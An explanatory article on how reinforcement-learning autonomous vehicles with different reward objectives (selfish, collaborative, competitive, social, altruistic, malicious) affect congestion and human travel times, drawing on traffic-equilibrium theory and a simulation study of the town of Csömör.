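# Route choice in traffic shared by human drivers and reinforcement-learning autonomous vehicles: how the vehicles' objectives affect congestion and human travel times

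## How drivers choose routes and how a vehicle can learn to

Route choice is a driver's decision about which roads to take from an origin to a destination. Most car trips in a city have several workable routes, and the travel time on each depends on how many other people choose it that day. An algorithm that chooses routes for some cars therefore changes the traffic for everyone else. In research on this question, an autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car whose route is chosen by an algorithm. Some studies, including the Jagiellonian University group's, isolate the effect of routing by making AVs accelerate, brake and give way exactly as human-driven cars do.

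Many of these algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to increase the reward over many repetitions. The designer decides what the reward measures. It can be the AV's own travel time or something that concerns other people, such as the average travel time of all traffic. The evidence on how this decision affects human drivers comes from simulations and mathematical models, much of it produced by one group in Kraków.

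### Why a road slows down

A junction or a narrow bridge lets through only so many cars per hour. Wardrop showed in his 1952 paper, *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, that a queue lengthens steadily for as long as cars arrive faster than that. Speed also falls as traffic increases, even before a lasting queue forms.

Planners usually compress all this into a formula that links travel time to the number of cars. A common one, the Bureau of Public Roads function, is

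t = t₀ (1 + α (q/Q)ⁿ)

Here t₀ is the free-flow time, or the travel time on an empty road, q is the number of cars that use the road in a given period, Q is the road's capacity, and α and n set the shape of the curve. With the traditional values, α = 0.15 and n = 4, a road at capacity takes 15% longer to drive than an empty one, and a road with twice that traffic takes 3.4 times as long as an empty one. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), the formula is attractive because it needs very little data. The free-flow time is the road's length divided by its speed limit, and the capacity is the number of lanes times a standard value (2,100 vehicles per hour for a freeway lane).

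Formulas that estimate travel time from the ratio of volume to capacity fit real streets only loosely. Measurements in *Innovations in Travel Demand Modeling, Volume 2* show that this ratio explained only about 30% of the variation in speed on arterial streets, where signal timing also matters. The formulas are useful for showing how a mechanism works, but much less useful for predicting travel times on a particular street.

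### Two roads and a thousand drivers

In *Social impact of CAVs* (connected autonomous vehicles), Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) used the formula with α = 1 and n = 2 to model a very small city that 1,000 drivers cross each morning by one of two roads. Road A is short and narrow and takes 5(1 + (q/500)²) minutes when q cars use it. Road B is long and wide and takes 15(1 + (q/800)²) minutes. When both roads are empty, A takes 5 minutes and B takes 15, so a lone driver would take A. But if all 1,000 drivers took A, each would need 25 minutes, and one driver who switched to the empty B would save nearly 10 of them.

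Drivers therefore move from A to B until the two times match. Wardrop thought it quite likely that real traffic settles this way, into a state where every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker. In this state, called the *user equilibrium*, no driver can shorten their own trip by switching routes while everyone else keeps to theirs. About 755 cars use A and 245 use B at equilibrium in the example, and every trip takes about 16.4 minutes. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) note in their encyclopedia article *Wardrop Equilibria* that transport planners have long used this state to predict what commuters will do. It is also the traffic version of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game gains by changing strategy alone.

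The equilibrium wastes time because each driver considers only their own travel time. With 755 cars on A, one more car slows each of the others by about 0.03 minutes, which adds up to almost 23 minutes of delay. One more car on B delays the others there by less than 3 minutes in total. So if one driver switches from A to B, that driver's trip takes about as long as before, and the other drivers save about 20 minutes in total.

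Each additional car moved saves less time than the one before, until an extra car would add the same amount to the city's total travel time on either road. The assignment of drivers to routes that has the lowest total travel time is called the *system optimum*. Here, about 597 cars use A and 403 use B, and the mean trip takes about 14.8 minutes instead of 16.4, roughly 10% less.

But the saving is very uneven. Road A now takes 12.1 minutes and road B takes 18.8, so drivers on A are more than 4 minutes better off than at equilibrium and drivers on B are more than 2 minutes worse off. Each of the 403 could cut their trip by over 6 minutes by going back to A, so the optimum does not last unless something keeps people on B. Taking turns on B would make the optimum fair over time. Drivers who choose for themselves have no reason to take their turn, but designers could train AVs to do so.

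The gain from moving from equilibrium to the optimum depends on how steeply travel time rises with traffic. Wardrop compared the two states in a hypothetical case with three routes and found that the optimum had no great advantage. Correa and Stier-Moses state that if travel time rises linearly with traffic, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum on any network. The ratio can be arbitrarily large if travel time curves upwards sharply enough. In the two-road city, the ratio is about 1.11.

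### How simulated human drivers decide

User equilibrium assumes that every driver knows the travel times and always picks the quickest route. Real drivers know only roughly how long their own recent trips took, so the simulation studies give each human driver a memory of those trips and a rule for choosing a route.

The memory holds one expected travel time per route, and after each trip the driver updates the estimate for the route they took. In the version that Jamróz and colleagues use, the new estimate is 80% old estimate and 20% latest experience. A driver who expects 16 minutes on A and needs 21 will expect 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 21 = 17 minutes next time. One slow trip changes the estimate only a little, and the estimate takes a couple of weeks to adjust to a lasting change. After ten more trips on the same route, the old estimate still carries about 11% of the weight. The estimate for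 the other route doesn't change, so a driver who stopped taking B after a traffic jam will keep expecting it to be slow until something makes them take it again.

The usual rule for choosing is the *logit* formula. If a driver expects a minutes on road A and b minutes on road B, the probability of taking A is

P(A) = exp(−a/β) / (exp(−a/β) + exp(−b/β))

The table gives the chance that a driver takes the faster of two roads. This chance depends only on the difference between a and b and on β, which sets how strongly that difference affects the choice.

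| β (minutes) | Faster by 1 minute | Faster by 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1.25 | 69% | 98% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 52% |

Drivers nearly always take the faster road when β is small and choose almost at random when it is large. The default in the two-road study is 5. Papers write the parameter in different ways. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which simulates the small Hungarian town of Csömör, multiplies the expected time by a negative β instead of dividing by a positive one, and gives each driver a value between −0.8 and −0.2. With times in minutes, those limits correspond to the rows for 1.25 and 5. In this notation, a larger magnitude means *less* randomness.

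The studies also differ in how they handle randomness in drivers' choices. The Csömör drivers draw their choice again every day. Jamróz and colleagues give each driver a fixed liking or dislike for each road, drawn once at the start. The logit percentages then describe the population, while each driver is fairly consistent, although 10% of choices are purely random. In later experiments, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness in *URB* (Urban Routing Benchmark) because many of the richer settings produced unstable traffic. Their drivers always take the route they expect to be fastest. These differences alone could explain some of the disagreement between results.

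The randomness also changes the baseline against which AVs are measured. With logit drivers (β = 5) on the two roads, traffic settles with about 670 cars on A, which then takes about 14.0 minutes, while B takes about 17.5. This is a stochastic user equilibrium, a state in which no driver *believes* they could do better by switching. The mean travel time is about 15.2 minutes, lower than the 16.4 of the exact user equilibrium, because drivers who take B by taste or by mistake relieve congestion on A. A car that reliably takes A saves three and a half minutes compared with one that takes B, but each additional car that does so slows the others on A.

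### Deep Q-learning for one choice a day

A learning AV faces the same decision as a human driver but makes it by a different method. In *deep Q-learning*, a neural network estimates the reward of each available action, and the vehicle usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward. In the Csömör study, for example, each AV has its own network and trains it only on its own trips. Akman and colleagues list all the study's settings.

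Each simulated day is an *episode* in which every driver makes one trip. Just before departure, the AV receives its *state*, a description of current traffic made up of six numbers. Each of the three possible routes has one number for the AVs that recently took it and one for the human drivers. The numbers include only vehicles that left in the previous five minutes and share the AV's origin and destination, and more recent departures weigh more. For example, a car that left 10 seconds ago adds 290 to its route's number, and one that left four minutes ago adds 60.

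The *action* is the choice of one route, which the AV follows until it arrives. The *reward* comes at the end of the day. For a selfish AV, it is the negative of its travel time, so a shorter trip scores higher, but the reward can also represent other objectives.

The network passes the six numbers through layers of 32, 64 and 32 units and outputs three reward estimates, one per route. Suppose these are −16, −19 and −17. The AV takes the first route, and the trip lasts 18 minutes, so the estimate was off by 2. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared error for states like this one. Because the day ends on arrival, the network only has to learn what reward each route tends to bring in each kind of traffic. In most uses of Q-learning, such as video games, the training target must also include the rewards that later moves may bring.

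The vehicle learns from a *replay buffer* of its last 256 experiences, not just from the latest trip. Training draws random batches of 32 from the buffer, which keeps one unusual day from dominating. At one trip a day, the buffer covers more than eight months.

A vehicle that always took the route with the best current estimate might never find out that another one is better. So it sometimes *explores*, ignoring the estimates and picking a route at random. In Csömör, the probability of exploring starts at 0.99 and is multiplied by 0.998 each episode (one day). It falls to about one half after 340 days, 13% after 1,000 and below 2% after 2,000.

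The AV has two built-in advantages over the human model. It observes what other drivers have just done, while the simulated humans rely only on memory. Once exploration has died down, it also has no personal route preferences and makes no random choices. When an AV beats the human average, some of the margin may come from these differences rather than from better learning.

### When many vehicles learn at once

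In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) put one AV into settled traffic on a simple network. Every algorithm they tried, including deep Q-learning, quickly found the best route. The other drivers kept to their habits, so what the AV learned one day still held the next.

The simplest way to train hundreds of vehicles is *independent learning*, in which each vehicle learns alone and treats all the others as part of its environment. Because the others are learning too, that environment keeps changing. In the two-road example, suppose 600 human drivers split 400 to A and 200 to B, and all 400 AVs take A. Road A then takes 17.8 minutes and B takes 15.9, so every AV has reason to think that B is better. If they all switch, A drops to 8.2 minutes and B rises to 23.4. Each AV drew a reasonable conclusion from its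 experience, but the conclusion became false because the others acted on it too.

The vehicles do not all switch routes on the same day, because they explore at random and update gradually. But both features also make learning harder. With exploration at 13%, about 50 of the 400 AVs choose at random on any given day, and the rest have to learn despite that noise. The vehicles also keep learning from trips stored in the replay buffer months ago, when the other vehicles behaved differently. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*, and the usual guarantees that learning will settle on a good answer no longer hold.

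One solution would be a single learner that chooses routes for all the AVs, but the number of combinations grows too fast for that. Ten vehicles with three routes each already have 59,049 joint choices. Some methods compromise by letting vehicles share information during training and then choose routes independently. Akman and colleagues test two of these in *URB* alongside independent learners. Independent learning remains common because it needs less computing and is easier to use with large numbers of vehicles.

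This matters when interpreting any result about objectives. If AVs are trained to help everyone but no one benefits, travel times alone are not enough to determine whether the objective is at fault or the vehicles never learned to pursue it.

### The usual experiment

Most of the Jagiellonian group's experiments follow one sequence, which the group has packaged as free software. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe the package and a typical run. The researcher supplies a road network and a list of trips, each with an origin, a destination and a departure time. A tool generates a handful of possible routes for each trip. Then:

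1. Human drivers make their trips for 100 days, updating their memories, until their choices are stable.
2. A chosen share of them become AVs. Each AV takes over the trip of the person it replaces.
3. The AVs train, usually for thousands of days.
4. Training stops, and everyone drives for another 100 days with fixed policies. These days supply the results.

The lengths of the learning periods vary. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave the human drivers 300 days and the AVs 10,000, equivalent to 27 years of daily commuting. The AVs' training days represent practice in a simulator before the vehicles go into service, and no one proposes to train them that way on real streets.

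While the AVs train, the human drivers in that study stop learning and choose routes according to the habits they formed in the first phase. This makes the AVs' task easier and the results easier to interpret, since the AVs' choices are then the main thing that has changed. But it leaves out how people would respond, presumably by eventually trying another road when theirs became slower. Unless an experiment turns human learning back on, its figures for human travel times are for drivers who don't adapt in this way.

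RouteRL calculates trip times by running the day's route choices through SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. SUMO moves each car through the streets individually, setting its speed by the gap to the car in front and making it wait at junctions. Congestion results from these interactions, not from a formula for the delay on each road. Cars on two routes that never share a street can still slow each other down if the routes cross at a busy junction, and a car that leaves ten minutes later can have a very different trip. In the two-road city, by contrast, travel times depend only on how many cars take each road.

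Because the AVs drive like everyone else, changes in travel times come from the routes they take, not from quicker reactions or closer spacing. The natural baseline for each trip is its travel time before the AVs arrived. Comparing the AVs' average with the human average in the same period is less reliable, because the two groups make different trips and one group's trips may be shorter.

The simulated city is still much simpler than a real one, and Psarou and colleagues list what such models leave out. Simulated drivers all make the same trip at the same time every day, whereas real people work irregular hours or stay at home. Real traffic also varies more randomly and has accidents. A simulated driver picks from a few routes, but a real network can have as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible ones.

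## The Csömör experiment: six objectives for 377 learning vehicles

In the Csömör study, Akman and colleagues trained 377 AVs on six objectives, one per experiment, and measured how travel times changed. The streets, trips, human drivers and learning method stayed the same, so differences between the results should come from the objective.

The group first presented the work in October 2024 at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Toulouse, and the paper appeared online in September 2025. Under the workshop's rules, reviewers did not know who had written a submission, every accepted paper became a poster, and there were no published proceedings (EWRL, 2024). COeXISTENCE, the group's EU-funded project, describes the workshop results as preliminary.

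The experiments ran on PARCOUR, the group's own software, which COeXISTENCE now lists as an early prototype of RouteRL. Both programs calculate travel times with SUMO. PARCOUR's repository contains the road network, the routes and the list of drivers, and RouteRL includes the Csömör network and the six objectives, so a reader could rebuild most of the study with either program.

### The town and its traffic

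In the simulation of Csömör, 1,200 drivers each make one trip a day from one of two origins to one of two destinations. A route generator with its logit parameter set to −0.1 produced three routes for each of the four origin–destination pairs, and these 12 routes never change. In the network file, the origins are the street segments 279952229#0 and 115604053, and the destinations are −115602933#2 and −441496282#1.

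Akman and colleagues assigned drivers to origins and destinations at random. They drew departure times, to the second, from a bell curve spread over one hour, so more cars left in the middle of the hour than at either end. On average, a car left every three seconds.

The routes meet at several junctions, where priority rules determine who waits. These rules matter as much as route length. For example, the longest of the three routes between the first origin and the first destination has priority at a few of the crossings, including the junction just before the destination. A car on that route takes longer to arrive but can hold up cars on the two shorter ones. An AV can therefore delay people on other routes, which cannot happen in the previous section's two-road model.

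### Three phases

Each experiment lasts 6,000 episodes, equivalent to more than 16 years of daily trips.

| Phase | Starts at episode | Drivers | Who learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settle | 1 | 1,200 humans | Humans |
| Shock | 1,000 | 823 humans, 377 AVs | AVs only |
| Adapt | 4,000 | 823 humans, 377 AVs | Humans and AVs |

On the first day of Settle, the human drivers expect every route to take as long as it would on empty roads. As they encounter congestion, they adjust their choices using the memory and logit choice rule described earlier. By episode 1,000, they have almost three years of daily experience.

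In Shock, AVs replace 377 randomly selected drivers, or 31% of the total. The same 377 are replaced in all six experiments, so each objective is tested on the same task. The remaining humans stop updating their memories.

During Adapt, human drivers start learning again, so they and the AVs can respond to each other. Many of the group's later experiments leave this step out. The main results compare average travel times over the last 100 episodes of Settle with those over the last 100 episodes of Adapt, so they include the human response. RouteRL's usual procedure has a separate test period with fixed AV policies, but this experiment does not, so the AVs are still learning during the final measurements.

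### Four travel times and six sets of weights

After each day, an AV's reward combines four travel times:

r = −(φ₁T_own + φ₂T_group + φ₃T_other + φ₄T_all)

T_own is the AV's own travel time, T_group is the average for AVs, T_other is the average for human drivers, and T_all is the average for both. The weights φ₁ to φ₄ define the objective. Akman and colleagues leave out the minus sign and have the AVs minimize the result, which is equivalent.

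| Objective | φ₁ (own) | φ₂ (AVs) | φ₃ (humans) | φ₄ (all) | What the AV tries to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shorten its own trip |
| Collaborative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Shorten its own trip and those of other AVs |
| Competitive | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Shorten its own trip and lengthen those of humans |
| Social | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Shorten its own trip and everyone's average |
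| Altruistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Shorten everyone's average |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Lengthen the trips of humans |

In this experiment, an "altruistic" AV tries to reduce the average travel time of all vehicles, including AVs, without favouring human drivers. Vehicles that pursued this *system objective* perfectly would move traffic towards the system optimum. In the two-road study, Jamróz and colleagues call the same aim "social" and use "altruistic" for a fleet that considers only human drivers.

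Akman and colleagues also state that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, but those of the competitive weights, 2 and −1, add up to 3. A misprint is unlikely, because the RouteRL documentation from COeXISTENCE has the same two numbers. Weights of ⅔ and −⅓ would satisfy the rule and rank the routes in the same order, so the objective would not change. But with 2 and −1, every reward is three times as large as under the rule, and a squared prediction error is nine times as large. This makes it harder to compare how well competitive AVs and the others learned.

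### One vehicle's reward under each objective

As an invented example, suppose an AV can take a direct route or a detour, and its averages cover 4 AVs, including itself, and 8 human drivers. If it takes the direct route, its own trip takes 10 minutes, and the average trip takes 11 minutes for the AVs, 14 for the humans and 13 for everyone together.

If the AV takes the detour, its trip lasts 12 minutes instead of 10, but it no longer delays anyone at a junction. Each human driver saves a minute, for a total of 8 minutes, and the other AVs' travel times don't change. The AV average rises to 11.5 minutes, the human average falls to 13, and the overall average falls to 12.5.

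| Objective | Reward, direct route | Reward, detour | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | −10 | −12 | Direct |
| Collaborative | −10.5 | −11.75 | Direct |
| Competitive | −6 | −11 | Direct |
| Social | −11.5 | −12.25 | Direct |
| Altruistic | −13 | −12.5 | Detour |
| Malicious | 14 | 13 | Direct |

Only the altruistic AV takes the detour. The malicious and selfish AVs both take the direct route, the malicious one because that slows the humans down and the selfish one because it is quick.

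The social AV's choice is more surprising, since half of its reward depends on the average travel time of all 12 vehicles. But each vehicle's time has only a one-twelfth weight in that average. The AV's own time counts once in full and again at one-twelfth weight, so a minute of it counts 13 times as much as a minute of anyone else's. With n vehicles in the average, the ratio is n + 1.

In Csömör, n is much larger than 12. The averages cover vehicles that depart within 300 seconds of the AV. If this window includes the five minutes before and the five minutes after the AV departs, and departures were spread evenly over the hour, it would contain about 200 vehicles. A minute of the social AV's own travel time would then count about 201 times as much as a minute of another driver's.

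In the two-road city from the previous section, a driver who moves from the short road to the long one at user equilibrium saves the others about 20 minutes in total. An altruistic AV would accept a trip up to 20 minutes longer to make this switch, while a social AV with 200 vehicles in its average would accept about 6 extra seconds.

The competitive objective has the same weakness. With about 137 humans in the window, a minute of the AV's own time counts about 270 times as much as a minute of delay for one human driver. The collaborative objective gives humans no weight. These three objectives are therefore close to the selfish one even before training starts. If all four lead to similar traffic, that is weak evidence about whether objectives matter in general, because the four rewards mostly favour the same routes.

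The problem for altruistic AVs is different: their reward weights everyone's time equally, but one vehicle's choice barely changes it. A choice that adds twenty minutes of total delay across 200 vehicles raises the average by 6 seconds. Hundreds of other drivers may have changed routes on the same day, which also moves the average, so the AV has to detect its own small effect among theirs. The result of a selfish AV's choice shows up directly in its own travel time.

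This is a *credit assignment* problem, in which a learner receives a shared result and must work out its own contribution. One remedy, which Psarou and colleagues trace to earlier work on cooperative systems, is a *difference reward*, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the vehicle had been absent or had taken a standard action. The rewards used in Csömör don't include this comparison.

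### Who counts as everyone

The 300-second window also limits which drivers count as "everyone." If an AV adds to a queue that delays drivers who leave ten minutes later, those drivers' lost time does not affect the AV's reward.

In RouteRL, COeXISTENCE's *Source code for routerl.environment.agent* applies the time window in both directions and also counts only vehicles with the same origin and destination as the AV. But the project's documentation defines T_all as the average for the whole network. The Csömör paper gives the time window but does not mention restricting the count by origin and destination.

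The difference matters because traffic from different origin–destination pairs shares junctions. Under the narrower definition, an altruistic AV could hold up drivers from the other three pairs without lowering its reward, and a malicious AV would gain nothing from delaying them. The average would also cover about 50 vehicles instead of 200, so each AV could more easily detect its effect on the vehicles included, but its objective would not match its name.

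### What each AV observes

Akman and colleagues call the six numbers in an AV's state the *warmth* of the routes. For an AV that leaves at time t, each number is

w = Σ (300 − (t − tⱼ))

where tⱼ is the departure time, in seconds, of each car counted in the five-minute window.

Warmth combines how many cars took a route with how recently they left, so different situations can look the same. One car that left 10 seconds ago gives the same warmth as two cars that left 155 seconds ago. A car that left six minutes ago contributes nothing, even if it is stuck in a queue ahead. The AV also receives no information about cars on the other three origin–destination pairs, although it may have to wait for them at a junction. The first AVs to leave each day see warmth values at or near zero, so they have to rely mostly on their experience of which route is usually best.

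The group has since changed what AVs observe. COeXISTENCE's *Observations* describes RouteRL's standard observation as a count of the cars that have taken each route so far that day. An optional number gives the AV's departure time. Akman and colleagues note in the RouteRL paper that this helps when several vehicles share one neural network. In Csömör, each AV has its own neural network and always leaves at the same time, so the number would never change. In their later work on social awareness, Psarou and colleagues give AVs an estimate of the travel time on each route, based on cars that left earlier, whereas the Csömör AVs have to learn how warmth relates to travel time.

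### 377 separate learners

Each AV has its own network and replay buffer, and explores at random independently of the others. Each network has 4,515 adjustable parameters, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) after every layer except the output. Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusts the parameters with a learning rate of 0.003.

An AV makes about 5,000 trips in an experiment, which is not much data for a network of this size. Random choices add useful variety to that data, but the AV makes them on only about 490 of the 3,000 days of Shock, mostly in the first few years. By the end of Shock, the probability of a random choice is about 0.24%, so on average fewer than one AV in the whole town chooses at random each day.

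This is also when the human drivers start learning again. If the schedule continues without a restart, each AV makes only about one random trip in the 2,000 days of Adapt. If the humans leave a road that the AVs have avoided for years and it becomes the quickest, an AV could still discover this if its estimate for its usual route got worse, or if the change in warmth happened to make the other road look better. But it would almost never try the road at random. The replay buffer helps little, because the early, more varied trips have long since dropped out of it.

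In the last phase, human drivers continue to vary their choices through the logit rule, while the AVs mostly revise their estimates of routes they already use. The AVs' behaviour at the end of the experiment may not be the best response to what the humans are doing by then.

### Limits of the design

Each experiment took around 18 hours on one graphics processor, and Akman and colleagues ran each one three times and averaged the results. Three runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side. The runs also use the same list of drivers, so they do not show how the results would change with different trips. For both reasons, small differences between objectives call for caution.

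The study covers a single town, with four origin–destination pairs and its own pattern of junction priorities, so a detour that relieves congestion in Csömör might cause it elsewhere. The AV share is also 31% in every experiment, so the study doesn't show how the results vary with that share. When Akman and colleagues ran RouteRL on a Manhattan network, AVs arrived sooner than human drivers under every objective they tried, but the advantage was smaller with 20% AVs than with 12.5%.

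The AVs cannot communicate, so two that leave at the same moment on the same trip cannot agree that one will take the slower road, or that they will take turns. This makes little difference to a selfish AV, but reducing everyone's travel time depends on how the vehicles divide themselves between routes. All six objectives in Csömör use independent learning, which may therefore suit some of them better than others. For a later test with malicious AVs in part of Cologne, the RouteRL team chose methods designed for vehicles that share a reward. The best of these was value decomposition networks, which treat the group's expected reward as the sum of an estimate from each vehicle.

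The study also has no comparison with AVs that choose routes at random, which affects the altruistic and malicious experiments most. If altruistic training failed completely and left the AVs spread evenly over the three routes, many would be on long routes and take longer to arrive, but some human drivers might arrive sooner because the best route was less crowded. AVs that had learned to make way for others could produce much the same averages. An additional experiment with 377 random AVs would have given a baseline for distinguishing learned altruism from random route choice.

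## What the six objectives did to travel times in Csömör

The four objectives whose reward includes the AV's own travel time had almost the same effect. The AVs' travel times fell by a little over 4%, and human drivers' travel times rose by less than 1%. Altruistic AVs made traffic slower overall, which is the opposite of their objective. Malicious AVs delayed human drivers but delayed themselves far more. The table compares the last 100 days before the AVs arrived with the last 100 days of the experiment.

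| Objective | AVs' trips | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 4.57% shorter | 0.70% longer | 0.96% shorter |
| Collaborative | 4.28% shorter | 0.71% longer | 0.86% shorter |
| Competitive | 4.59% shorter | 0.75% longer | 0.93% shorter |
| Social | 4.21% shorter | 0.66% longer | 0.87% shorter |
| Altruistic | 23.06% longer | 0.27% shorter | 7.06% longer |
| Malicious | 36.29% longer | 5.43% longer | 15.12% longer |

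On a ten-minute trip, a selfish AV would save 27 seconds, and a human driver sharing the roads with selfish AVs would take 4 seconds longer. Malicious AVs would delay the human driver by 33 seconds and themselves by more than three and a half minutes. An altruistic AV would arrive over two minutes later, and the human driver would save less than 2 seconds.

### How the totals follow from the two groups

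The 377 AVs make up 31.4% of the traffic and the 823 human drivers 68.6%. In the selfish experiment, the AVs' saving cut the average travel time by 0.314 × 4.57 = 1.44%, and the humans' loss raised it by 0.686 × 0.70 = 0.48%, for a net reduction of 0.96%. Human drivers lost about one minute for every three that the selfish AVs saved. In the altruistic experiment, the AVs lost about 39 minutes for every minute that human drivers gained. Malicious AVs lost about three minutes for every minute of delay they caused.

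This weighting by headcount reproduces all six totals to within 0.01 percentage points, so both columns probably use the same baseline, the average travel time of all 1,200 drivers before the AVs arrived. If Akman and colleagues had instead compared each group with its own earlier times, the match would be this close only if the two groups' average travel times had initially been within about 0.2% of each other. Two random groups with a mix of short and long trips would usually differ by more.

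If so, some of each group's change could reflect which drivers were in it. For example, if the 377 drivers who became AVs already had trips 1% shorter than average, the other 823 had trips 0.46% longer than average before any AVs were introduced, which would account for most of the 0.70% loss in the selfish experiment. The same 377 drivers became AVs in every experiment, so this problem doesn't affect the totals or the differences between objectives. But it leaves both the size and the direction of the small human losses in the first four rows uncertain.

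Comparing AVs with human drivers is even harder in RouteRL, COeXISTENCE's later software. According to its documentation page *PettingZoo environment*, AVs replace only drivers who leave after the first quarter of departures. These drivers meet different traffic from those who leave earlier. The Csömör paper describes its own selection of drivers only as random.

### Four objectives with one effect

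Across the first four objectives, the AVs' saving ranges from 4.21% to 4.59%, a difference of about 2 seconds on a ten-minute trip. The human loss varies by half a second. Both the saving and the loss were largest with competitive AVs and smallest with social AVs, which is roughly the order you would expect from their rewards. But the paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and with three runs per objective, differences this small could easily be chance.

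The reward weights lead one to expect this similarity. One vehicle's route hardly changes the averages, so in all four cases the AV's own travel time determines which route it chooses. Collaborative AVs did slightly worse as a group than selfish ones, although the group's average made up half of their reward.

The four experiments are therefore nearly the same as twelve runs of one experiment. They are good evidence that self-interested AVs produce this result in Csömör, with these trips and these simulated humans. A real test of concern for others would need very different weights. If everyone's average travel time covers 200 vehicles, its weight would have to be about 200 times the weight on the AV's own time for another driver's minute to count even half as much as the AV's own, and that reward would be almost the same as the altruistic one.

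### Why altruistic AVs made traffic worse

The average trip took about 7.5% less time with selfish AVs than with altruistic ones, even though the altruistic AVs' objective was to shorten the average trip. They would have come much closer to that objective by driving like the selfish AVs, but they didn't learn to do so. The altruistic result therefore can't be fully explained by AVs giving up good routes so that others could use them.

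Akman and colleagues conclude that altruism is difficult to implement in their setting, but they don't test why. Judging from the design, the most likely reason is the credit assignment problem, because one vehicle has little effect on an average over hundreds of vehicles.

To estimate roughly how large the problem is, suppose one of two routes is a minute faster, each driver's travel time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one minute, and drivers' times vary independently.

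- **A selfish AV** sees a difference of 60 seconds against noise of 60 seconds. To measure the difference with a standard error half its size, it needs about 8 trips on each route.
- **An altruistic AV** with 200 vehicles in its average sees a difference of 60/200 = 0.3 seconds. The average varies by 60/√200, or about 4.2 seconds, which is 14 times as much. It needs about 1,600 trips on each route.

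The number of trips an AV needs grows in proportion to the number of vehicles in the average. An AV in Csömör makes only about 160 random trips on each route during the 3,000-day Shock phase, and its replay buffer holds 256 trips in total. If the average covers only the roughly 50 vehicles with the same origin and destination, as in RouteRL's code, the AV still needs about 400 trips per route, which is too many.

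The assumption of independence makes the task look easier than it is. Drivers in the same queue are late together, so a real average varies more than the calculation assumes, and early in training hundreds of AVs are also choosing at random. But the number of trips needed depends heavily on how much delay a choice causes. If the better route saves other drivers five minutes in total, about 64 trips per route are enough. An altruistic AV could therefore learn to avoid a route on which it seriously delayed others, even if it could not tell apart two routes on which it caused little delay.

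This also explains why the AVs' own trips became so long. An altruistic AV's own travel time makes up only one two-hundredth of its reward, so if it settles on a slow route that doesn't delay anyone else, it has almost no incentive to switch back to a quick one.

Research on learning in groups supports the general mechanism. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng proved that if agents learn only from the average of everyone's rewards, the number of trials they need can grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent's individual reward is available and the agents explore enough, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of the number of agents. Their difficult case resembles a day in Csömör, with each agent choosing once between two actions, one of which is right, before the trial ends.

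The theorem does not prove that altruistic AVs had to fail, though. For 377 agents, the formula gives a minimum of about 20 trials, and the Csömör AVs had 5,000. That minimum applies even to a central learner that knows what every agent did and can work backwards from the average, whereas the AVs did not know what every agent did. When Bagnell and Ng simulated up to 400 agents, they gave the learner with the shared reward a model of how each agent's action contributes to that reward. A method they tried without such a model did considerably worse.

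*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compares training on a team reward with training on individual rewards. A team reward is noisy for an independent learner, which has no information about what the others did. Using a team reward instead of individual rewards made little difference to a method called MAPPO, in which the part of the program that evaluates actions during training is given everyone's choices. Altruistic AVs might therefore do better in Csömör with the same reward and a different training method.

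Two other studies connect the problem to the number of learners. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes 168 agents choosing which nights of the week to attend an event, much like choosing among roads that can become crowded. It predicts that a reward shared by all 168 will be hard for any one of them to learn from. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the noise in teams of language-model agents. For one role, the shared reward was about 2.4 times as noisy as an estimate of the agent's own contribution in teams of three, and about 11 times as noisy in teams of nine. Reducing the noise did not improve training in the teams of three, but it raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in the teams of nine, though the margin of error extended almost to zero improvement.

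The results for malicious AVs are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their reward is also an average, taken over roughly 137 human drivers, yet human trips became 5.43% longer, which is the outcome the AVs were rewarded for. If averaging had prevented all learning, altruistic and malicious AVs should have affected human drivers in about the same way. The layout of the town's junctions may explain why they didn't.

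### Three routes and a junction

Akman and colleagues look closely at one of the four origin–destination pairs, where drivers choose between Routes 0, 1 and 2. Self-interested AVs favour Route 0, Route 1 is the middle option, and Route 2 is the long route with priority at the last junction.

Self-interested AVs crowded onto the best routes, and slightly more human drivers ended up on Route 2. Social AVs did much the same. Altruistic AVs were less concentrated on Route 0 and used the slower routes too. Route 1 became more attractive, and some human drivers moved to it from the other two. Malicious AVs spread out more evenly than any other kind and used Route 2 more.

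Drivers on Routes 0 and 1 must wait at the last junction for a gap in the traffic from Route 2. Long queues can form there in the middle of the simulated hour, when most cars are on the road.

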